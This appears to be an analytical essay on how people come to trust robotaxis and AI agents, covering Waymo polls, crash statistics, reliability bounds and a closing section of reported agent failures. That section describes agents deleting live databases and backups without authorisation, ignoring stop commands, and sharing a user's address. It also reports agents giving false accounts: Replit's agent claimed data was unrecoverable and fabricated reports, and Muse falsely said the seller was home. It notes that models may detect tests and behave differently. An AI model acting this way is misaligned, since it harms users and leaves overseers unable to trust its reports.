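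In San Francisco, by contrast, the share of voters who supported allowing driverless passenger services rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is a political group that favours robotaxis, but its question was fairly neutral and offered equal numbers of answers for and against. However, GrowSF asked whether the city should allow the cars, and someone can support that without being willing to ride in one.

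A 2026 poll for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported in an article that Mass Transit republished, found less enthusiasm. Of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. GrowSF's poll didn't offer a mixed-feelings option, so the drop from its 67% to 42% doesn't mean that opinion had turned against the cars. Many of GrowSF's "somewhat support" answers, 29% of the total, may have come from people who would have chosen that option. Together, the polls suggest that most voters in the city will accept robotaxis, though many of them still have doubts.

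### Riding in the cars, seeing them and reading about them

GrowSF attributes the change to familiarity and to Waymo's reliability and safety record, but its poll can't separate their effects. The poll also can't show that critics "have been won over", as GrowSF puts it, unless the same people answered both times.

Riding in the cars may well make people more comfortable, but they can't learn from it whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose the tenant takes a five-mile robotaxi ride twice a week, or 520 miles a year. At the crash rate in the IIHS study, she would be in a police-reportable crash about once every 1,500 years, compared with about once every 470 years at the human rate. She will probably never be in one at either rate, so her rides would feel the same if the car were three times as likely to crash.

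A robotaxi passenger can learn whether the car brakes smoothly, gives cyclists room and stops where she asked. Lee and See would call this information about the car's process, and it may be enough for her to relax. But her trust would then rest on how the car drives when nothing goes wrong. The difference in crash rates between robotaxis and human drivers shows up only in the combined miles of a great many passengers.

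Published statistics could fill that gap. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, the most common, given by 30%, was that the cars were safer than human driving. Another 16% said they were safer than ride-shares, though this may refer to being alone with a stranger rather than to crashes. The poll didn't ask where these beliefs came from, and people can favour something first and find reasons afterwards. The IIHS study can't explain the results of any of these polls because it was published after them, in July 2026, but Waymo had published its own comparisons earlier.

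JD Power's results give reason to doubt that information alone is enough to produce trust. The share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, but the confidence index stayed the same. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of safety statistics, because people can know what a self-driving car is without knowing how often it crashes. People may also expect more than a better-than-average driver. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who helped found the group that worked with JD Power on the index, told Sataua that people want robots to be better than humans and that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

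Seeing the cars every day may also increase trust. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, describes the results of a survey of more than 3,000 people as a case of "seeing is believing". Of those living where Waymo operates, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo's areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere.

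People in those areas were probably more willing to try robotaxis even before the service arrived, though. Waymo launched in large cities, and in the Marist poll 31% of big-city residents said they were very likely to try a robotaxi, compared with 14% of people in suburbs and 9% in rural areas. Younger people in the same poll were much more willing than older ones. Companies also have good reason to launch where they expect to be welcome. Some of the gap between 52% and 34% would therefore exist even without the service. To isolate the effect of the cars, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after the service arrived and compare them with people in similar cities that didn't have it.

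The San Francisco polls come closer to that because they follow one city over time. But the robotaxis on its streets also changed. In September 2023 Waymo shared the city with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise stopped driverless operations the next month, but it accounted for 32 of the 57 police-reportable crashes that the two companies' driverless cars had in San Francisco from 2021 to 2024. Cruise never published its mileage, so outsiders can't tell whether its crash rate was higher than Waymo's, or by how much. Voters may still have become happier with robotaxis partly because the company with more crashes had left.

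Opinions of the same cars also differ by political group. In the *Chronicle* poll, 54% of moderates thought self-driving cars were a good thing and 10% were negative, while 25% of progressives were positive and 30% negative. Progressives may have been thinking about drivers' jobs or the power of large technology companies, concerns that crash statistics don't address.

Living alongside robotaxis that mostly behave well probably makes people more willing to accept them, but there is little evidence that people adjust their trust to the crash rate. San Francisco had the smallest measured safety advantage of the three cities with enough data to judge, yet polls show the largest rise in support there.

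### How Cruise and Waymo lost confidence

Cruise's withdrawal began with a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, then dragged her, probably injuring her further. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash, and one in 2018 in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. They give no survey figures for the loss of confidence, but both programmes certainly shut down. A California Assembly document says Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

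The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, later placed Cruise under a consent order because the company had failed to report the crash fully. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the crash raised doubts about Cruise's ability, and the incomplete report about its integrity.

Doubts about a company's integrity do more damage because they affect the rest of its record. The crash data IIHS used consists largely of descriptions the companies wrote, nearly all with parts blacked out. Companies also report mileage voluntarily. If a company leaves out something important about one crash, a regulator has less reason to believe its account of the others, and a long run of good reports loses much of its value.

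Waymo's largest public failure so far, which involved no reported crash, began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

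Waymo explained that its remote staff couldn't respond quickly because too many cars had requested help at the same time. When traffic lights go out, some human drivers handle it badly, but they don't all stop together. A fleet that shares software and remote staff can fail everywhere at once. Crashes per mile don't measure this kind of failure, because a Waymo that stops without crashing can still delay an ambulance carrying a patient who never chose to rely on one.

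At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described the improvements it was making, but it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Waymo refused openly, unlike Cruise, which had given an incomplete report, but the supervisors still lacked the figures they needed to judge whether the same thing could happen again.

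The blackout doesn't seem to have turned the public against robotaxis. JD Power's index was 39 both before and after it, and more than twice as many San Francisco voters in the *Chronicle* poll still had a positive view as had a negative one. Waymo was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week in January 2026, by Kothari's account, and more than half a million in November. Those totals cover a growing number of cities, so ridership could have fallen in San Francisco, but there is no sign of passengers leaving in large numbers. Lee and See's warning that trust can collapse after a single failure may apply better to people who were in the cars or stuck behind them than to a whole population.

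### The freeway suspensions

Waymo began having trouble on freeways five months after it started carrying passengers on them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the incidents. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking closed lanes and entered active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

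*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who described a car that "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, and who "felt utterly helpless". The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that Waymo offered three free rides to a passenger who had feared dying.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. Waymo first returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report, but Bay Area passengers were still waiting for freeway rides at the end of July.

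The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. A Waymo also tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". This time the regulator made the decision, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

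At the end of November the suspension was still in force. Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for the freeway problem, and its only remedy so far was to keep them off freeways. It had also recalled the same vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, but it had already fixed that problem. Its rides on ordinary streets continued. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show it can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to the state's freeways. Until then it is testing there with a trained specialist in the car, so on freeways it is back at the safety-driver stage.

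### Why a good average doesn't cover every condition

Waymo's low crash rate and the DMV's warning are compatible, because an average over all miles is very weak evidence about conditions that make up a tiny share of them. As an invented example, suppose that one mile in a thousand runs through a construction zone, and that robotaxis and human drivers crash at the rates below.

| | Crashes per million ordinary miles | Crashes per million construction-zone miles | Average over all miles |
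|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 1 | 50 | 1.05 |
| Human drivers | 4 | 10 | 4.01 |

The robotaxis' average crash rate is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 50, or about 1.05. These robotaxis have 74% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but in construction zones they are five times as dangerous. If their crash rate there doubled, their average would rise only to about 1.10.

Waymo hasn't published enough data for anyone to fill in the real table. To judge how its cars handle lane closures, an outsider would need to know how many closures they encountered as well as how many they drove into. Eleven failures would be a small number out of 100,000 closures that autumn, but an alarming one out of 100. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those eleven cases, so they wouldn't appear in its injury figures.

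The IIHS study covers driving up to December 2024 and has no freeway data, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. When the study came out in July 2026, Waymo was returning to freeways after the first suspension. Anyone who trusted a Waymo on freeways because of the 68% figure was applying the record outside the operating domain that produced it. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new places or other companies, and the same reasoning applies to new kinds of road.

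Waymo has run into other conditions like this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns an empty Waymo that encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026. The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to the *Chronicle*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns cars that drove past stopped school buses. That fault was limited to software released between August and November 2025, so an update can introduce a problem that was absent from the earlier record. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) observes that the company's expansion keeps exposing its cars to situations they are not prepared to handle.

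The total already includes floods, buses and construction zones, in proportion to how often the cars met them. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for a typical trip across Phoenix is therefore right to use the average, which favours the Waymo. But the average is a poor guide to whether the cars should start driving on freeways, enter a city with snow or go out in a blackout, because each of those decisions changes how often they meet each kind of condition.

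Many people seem to be worried about those conditions. In JD Power's survey, 58% were concerned about how self-driving vehicles handle emergencies, and 51% about how they perform in bad weather and heavy traffic. After the blackout and the freeway suspensions, these worries look reasonable, and the safety statistics could not have settled them. Companies sometimes treat them instead as a failure to take in those statistics.

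## What a record without failures can prove

Teoh and colleagues studied 50 million miles of driving, but the tenant may have only fifty emails to go on, all faultless as far as she knows. Most users will judge an agent on a record about this short. A simple calculation shows how low a failure rate such a record can prove.

### How much fifty faultless emails prove

Suppose the agent has the same chance, *p*, of getting any email wrong, and that each email is independent of the others. The chance that it gets *n* emails right in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10%, the agent would get fifty right in a row only about once in 200 attempts, so the tenant can reasonably rule out a failure rate that high. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left satisfies

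(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which rearranges to

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For fifty emails the bound is 5.8%, so the tenant can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than about one email in 17 wrong. For long records the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Faultless actions in a row | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Time needed at 20 actions a week |
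|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Half a week |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.5 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.9 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 29 years |

The 5.8% bound is an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, not an estimate of it. The agent may fail far less often, but fifty emails are too few to establish that, because even an agent that fails on 2% of emails would handle all fifty without a failure 36% of the time.

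The acceptable failure rate depends on the stakes. Under the λ/(1 + λ) rule for spam filters, an action needs 99.9% certainty if a mistake would be 999 times as bad as holding back needlessly. Proving that an agent is that reliable takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

### What the tenant believed beforehand

The 95% is how often the method works, not the probability that this particular agent is good. To get that probability, the tenant has to say what she believed before the first email. If she had no idea, she could treat every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule then turns *s* successes and *f* failures into the probability distribution Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1).

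Fifty successes give Beta(51, 1). Its mean is 51/52, so she should put the probability that the next email is right at about 98%. The probability that the agent's true success rate is below *x* is *x*⁵¹, which equals 5% when *x* is about 94.3%. She can therefore be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 5.7%, almost the same figure as before.

The chance that the next fifty emails will all be faultless too is only 51/101, or just over 50%.

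If the fifty-first email goes wrong, the distribution becomes Beta(51, 2), and the estimated failure rate rises from 1.9% to 3.8%. After *n* emails without a failure, the first failure raises the estimate from 1/(*n* + 2) to 2/(*n* + 3), which roughly doubles it however long the clean record was. Some of the sharp loss of trust that follows a first mistake may therefore be reasonable.

A uniform prior is a strange starting point for a product that somebody has tested. Suppose the tenant had good grounds to start from Beta(99, 1), which has a mean of 99%. Fifty faultless emails would update this to Beta(149, 1), with a mean of 99.3% and a 5th percentile of 98%. Most of her confidence would come from what she knew before the emails.

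A safety researcher makes a similar point about cars in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Nobody would develop a self-driving car without many precautions, so the researcher and colleagues asked how much the car's driving record adds to the confidence people already had. This is more realistic than assuming they had no confidence at the start, but that earlier confidence needs evidence too.

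Some developers already use the Beta calculation to decide when an agent may act alone. Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* describes a system that keeps a separate record for each type of task, starting from a uniform prior. An agent qualifies to act without approval when its estimated success rate is at least 85% and a measure of uncertainty, 2/(*n* + 2), is no more than 15%. Twelve unedited approvals meet both conditions, but after twelve faultless trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. The system also checks the stakes and can still send the action to the user, and it relies heavily on this check for anything important.

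### How far robotaxis have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's much larger fleet covered about 51 million driverless miles between April and June 2026, a pace at which 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

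But 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths. To estimate a death rate similar to the human one to within 20%, a company would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If its cars were 20% safer than people, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. The safer the cars are, the longer it takes to measure their failure rate precisely, because there are fewer failures to count. The human rate also changes over time, and had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

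*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models like this one use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair for some of the RAND calculations, but it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula. It also matters little for the figure of 11 billion miles, because about 99 deaths would occur over that distance.

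The choice of what to count matters more. The blog Driverless Future argues that researchers should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. For a fleet, the fairest measure is how often one of its vehicles is in a fatal crash. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate is lower than that.

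Waymo has driven almost twice as far, and its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. According to Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, federal records show no earlier fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo. The car was slowing to turn and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reports that another car then hit the motorcycle and the rider died.

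Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault. Both still belong in the count, because the figure for human drivers also includes those who were hit while waiting at a light. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, is not covered by the published mileage. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV threw a pedestrian into the path of an empty Waymo, and that police blamed nobody.

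Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the 271 million miles Waymo drove up to June 2026. If that estimate is right, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The estimate is also rough, because the human crash rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of cities. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatalities.

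The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. Luck can't plausibly explain that gap. Waymo's cars probably reduce deaths too, but perhaps by less than 95%. If the three crashes include both fatal ones, two-thirds of Waymo's crashes of this severity were fatal, compared with roughly a tenth of human drivers'.

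The IIHS study covered enough miles to show that robotaxis had ordinary crashes less often than human drivers. Counts of rare, independent events vary by about the square root of the expected number, so 64 crashes give an approximate 95% interval of 64 ± 1.96 × 8, or about 48 to 80. An exact calculation gives 49.3 to 81.7. Over 50 million miles, that is 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles, around an observed rate of 1.28. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so even the top of the interval is 60% lower.

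The same 50 million miles were too few to show whether Waymo had more or fewer crashes with cyclists than human drivers. It had three police-reportable ones, 19% more per mile than human drivers, but the confidence interval ran from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many. By June 2026, Waymo had reported nine crashes that injured cyclists, while human drivers would have had about 65 over the same distance. The two counts measure slightly different things, but the additional miles removed most of the uncertainty.

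### What the calculations assume

All these calculations treat the trials as alike. Most of the tenant's fifty emails were probably routine, and people tend to give a new agent easy work first. Suppose one email in 100 commits her to something, and the agent gets all of those wrong. It would still have a 61% chance of sending fifty faultless emails, because that is the chance that none of the fifty involves a commitment.

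People can test whether a record carries over to new conditions. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars in Atlanta had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over their first 5.4 million miles. Its record on city streets evidently carried over to another city's streets, but it did not reliably predict how the cars would handle construction zones on freeways.

The trials must also be independent. If the fifty emails were really five batches of ten, each written from a single template, the agent may have got each batch right or wrong as a whole. The tenant would then have only five trials, and the bound would rise from 5.8% to 45%. Waymo's cars stalled together in the San Francisco blackout, so thousands of uneventful trips on ordinary days were weak evidence of how the cars would perform that night.

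An unnoticed failure counts as a success in the record. If the tenant would notice only one mistake in five, she has to multiply the bound by five, and fifty apparently faultless emails show only that the agent fails less than 29% of the time. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants noticed an attack about one time in five when every reply carried a reminder. Robotaxi sensors rarely miss a collision, but crash counts leave out near misses like those in the closed freeway lanes.

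Finally, someone has to count an agent's successes as well as its failures. A list of its mistakes is hard to interpret without the number of tasks it completed, just as a list of Cruise's crashes is hard to interpret without its mileage.

### When the software changes

The formula also assumes that the system being judged is the one that produced the record. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that an earlier version drove. The problem is worse for a user with a short record. If the provider replaced the model behind the tenant's agent after her fortieth email, she has only ten faultless emails from the new version, and the bound rises to 26%.

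Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few to detect differences. Waymo says it tests each new release separately against set criteria before its cars use it. Engineers can also replay old cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

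A replay can show that a new version handles situations engineers already know about. It is weaker evidence about faults that an update introduces, or about the people who work with the software. Waymo said that on 17 November 2025 it finished installing a fix for cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents happened after that date, so a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

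The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, reports that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin drove past a school bus with its stop arms out after a worker in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt. Replaying old cases through the software alone would not have caught the worker's mistake.

Another way to answer Reimer is to look only at recent miles. Waymo's figures imply about 156 crashes with injuries over 220.6 million miles through March 2026, and 183 over 271.3 million through June. That leaves about 27 crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.77. The rate through March was 0.71, so there is no sign that the newer software is worse, although later corrections could change these totals. Three months of driving gave enough miles to check the injury rate, but far too few to check the death rate. When software changes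 often, its most serious failures may be too rare to measure before the next version arrives.

Developers can rerun old tasks on a new version of an agent too, though some models may detect the test and behave differently. Schachter's system treats a change of model as a reason to be less certain, because the agent's record comes from the previous model. After one update, the quality of an agent's emails dropped, and within two weeks the system had gone back to asking for approval. Schachter attributes this to the system's discount on old evidence. But as described, the discount applies only to types of task that have been idle for a week, so the user's rejections, which count double, may have contributed more.

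### What would count as a mile

Miles are easy to count, but they aren't all driven under the same conditions. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, probably because Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. AI agents have no similar benchmark for how often people make mistakes in the same tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord.

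The simplest unit to count for an agent is a single action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Counting actions produces large totals, but most actions are harmless. Anthropic judged only about 8,000 of nearly a million API actions to be irreversible. If an agent completed a million actions with the same mix and no failures, the record would show a failure rate below about 3 in a million overall, but only below about 1 in 2,700 for irreversible actions.

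Small risks also add up over a task. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each step has about a 1.2% chance of going wrong somewhere in a 125-step task. A user who asks for a flight cares whether she gets it, so completed tasks of a stated type are a better unit to count than steps. Irreversible actions need to be counted separately, because an agent can finish a task correctly and still do something nobody wanted along the way.

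Failure is also harder to define for an agent than for a car, and even crash counts include many crashes the car could hardly have prevented. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of 78 serious crashes.

Schachter measures an agent's success by how the user responds to its work. A draft that the user approves unchanged counts as one success, but a draft counts as only 0.3 if the user rewrites between 16% and 40% of it. Before scoring edits this way, Schachter found that agents were qualifying to act alone on work that users had been quietly correcting. The method can't detect a mistake that the user approves. It also has less evidence to use once the agent starts acting alone, because the user then sees what the agent did only in a morning summary.

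### Pooled records and personal ones

A provider can learn an agent's failure rate much faster than any one user can. Imagine that 100,000 people each have an agent send fifty emails, and that the agent gets one in 10,000 wrong. The provider has five million emails and about 500 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 9%. About 99,500 users have a clean record, and they can't tell from it whether they have this agent or one that is a hundred times worse. The other 500 or so have seen a failure and may think the agent is much less reliable than it is. If the tenant's emails are typical, she should give more weight to the provider's record than to her own.

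But the tenant's emails may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 of the five million emails are about leases, and the agent gets 100 of those wrong. That 10% failure rate adds only 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate. The provider could find the problem by separating the lease emails, but the tenant can't unless the provider publishes results by type of task. Separating them also leaves a smaller sample, so even 1,000 faultless lease emails would prove only that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

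Schachter first gave each agent a single score, and agents with a good record on routine tasks carried out new and risky ones without asking. Keeping a separate score for each type of task solved that, but agents began every new type with no record. A provider could combine the two approaches by using everyone's results on a type of task as the prior for a new user. If the provider's record on lease emails supported a prior of Beta(99, 1), the tenant could start with that prior and update it as she watched her own agent work. She would then need results from far fewer of her own emails, as long as her lease resembled other people's.

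A failure rate also leaves out how much each failure costs. Suppose an agent makes a £20 mistake once in every 1,000 actions and a £100,000 mistake once in every million. The small mistakes cost an average of 2p per action and the large ones 10p, so the large ones account for five-sixths of the expected loss. Yet a record of a million actions has a 37% chance of containing no large mistake. From such a record, the provider could correctly report that mistakes cost about £20 each and miss most of the risk.

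To allow for an unseen loss like that, someone has to work out what the agent could do with the access it has, such as how much it can spend or what it can sign. Schachter's system assigns higher stakes to larger sums, but only up to twice the usual level for that type of task. A payment a thousand times the normal size therefore gets no more caution than one twice the normal size.

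## Reported failures of agents acting for users

Reports of past failures show what kinds of damage an agent could do with the access it has and how that damage comes about, but not how likely it is. The table lists six cases.

| Date | What the agent did | Setting | Main cause | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Replit's coding agent deleted a live database | A user's trial of the product | Unauthorised action, then a false report | The deletion |
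| February 2026 | An OpenClaw agent deleted over 200 emails | Ordinary use | Lost instruction | Unclear |
| April 2026 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups | Ordinary use | Unauthorised action | The deletion, but not 30 hours of disruption |
| July 2026 | A Claude model sent police a false tip | Company test | Ambiguous task | Nobody had acted on the tip |
| September 2026 | Meta's Muse gave a seller's address to a buyer | Ordinary use | Disputed authority, plus false messages | Nothing |
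| November 2026 | A shopping agent added 72 eggs to an order | Ordinary use | Unexplained mistake | Little was at stake |

### Instructions the agent lost or misread

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The agent gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her real inbox.

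The real inbox was so large that the session exceeded the amount of text the model can work with at once. The software compressed the earlier part of the session, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent then deleted more than 200 emails. Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer hosting it. It is unclear how many of the emails she could restore.

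Yue had done roughly what people who expect trust to grow from a track record would advise. She started with low stakes, kept the right to approve every deletion, and gave the agent more access only after it had done well. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success there didn't show how the agent would behave when compaction occurred. This explanation is Yue's own and may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

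The egg order did much less harm. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor, Matt Smith, gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and received four 18-egg cartons, though eggs weren't on the list. The agent's message mentioned "the cart you checked out", which suggests that Smith completed the purchase himself without noticing the eggs. If so, the final check that most people in surveys ask for didn't prevent the mistake.

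The false tip came from a test at Anthropic. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in and sent the site's form, indicating it might have information about a case. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date they learned of it from Anthropic as 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

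The model arguably followed its instructions, since performing an example task on a page with a form can easily mean submitting the form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". The impact in Philadelphia was small partly by luck, because only the spam label stopped the tip. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that Anthropic thinks clearer task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

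### Actions beyond what the user authorised

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, says that a coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent had run into an access problem during a routine task and guessed at a solution without checking. MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some of PocketOS's clients, though the company eventually recovered the data.

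Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, advises people to delegate tasks that are bounded, observable and reversible. The task at PocketOS probably looked like one of those, but the agent's access wasn't properly bounded, because the company hadn't realised that the agent could reach anything so destructive. Spinellis also recommends giving an agent no more authority than the job requires, which would have helped more here than choosing a safe-looking task.

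Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a live database, despite a freeze on all changes. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, had declared the freeze while trying out the product.

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new assistant, Muse, manage a listing for a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* investigation, reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" Robb was not there and didn't know that anyone was coming. The buyer gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse sent an apology in Robb's name for having been "tied up".

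Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to share it. An agent could reasonably infer that a pickup address is meant for whoever is picking the item up, just as the tenant's agent could infer that "reply to the landlord" covered both of his questions. Sood (2026) writes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it is unclear whether Muse overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. According to *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Meta executive David Singleton said that in other reports the company had looked into, Muse had been following users' direct instructions. That may be true of those reports, and it may even explain why Muse shared Robb's address, but it doesn't explain why Muse said he was at home.

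### Instructions from other people

None of the six failures began with a prompt injection. That is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since victims can't report an attack they don't notice, and most participants in Li and colleagues' experiment didn't notice the attack.

People can also steer an agent without hidden text, just by talking to it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an experiment in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where journalists persuaded an agent running a small shop to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. A landlord negotiating with the tenant's agent could try the same and would have a stronger motive than the journalists did.

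### False reports of what happened

After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried to restore an earlier version anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described this restore feature. The agent's false claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion by persuading him not to try. Lemkin also said the agent had fabricated reports and user data, according to SFist (2025).

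When a user relies on an agent's own account of its work, the track record they build up is affected by the agent's errors in both doing the work and describing it. Robb received no notice of the failed sale, so his record with Muse would have looked clean that evening.

Agents' explanations of their mistakes are no more reliable. Replit's agent said it had "panicked", the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, and Muse wrote that it had never asked for consent. A model can produce plausible confessions like these without any access to the real cause. Smith's agent first suggested it had misread the line for eggs on his list, then dropped that explanation when he pointed out there was no such line. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advises caution about the details of the PocketOS case, because some of them come from the chatbot.

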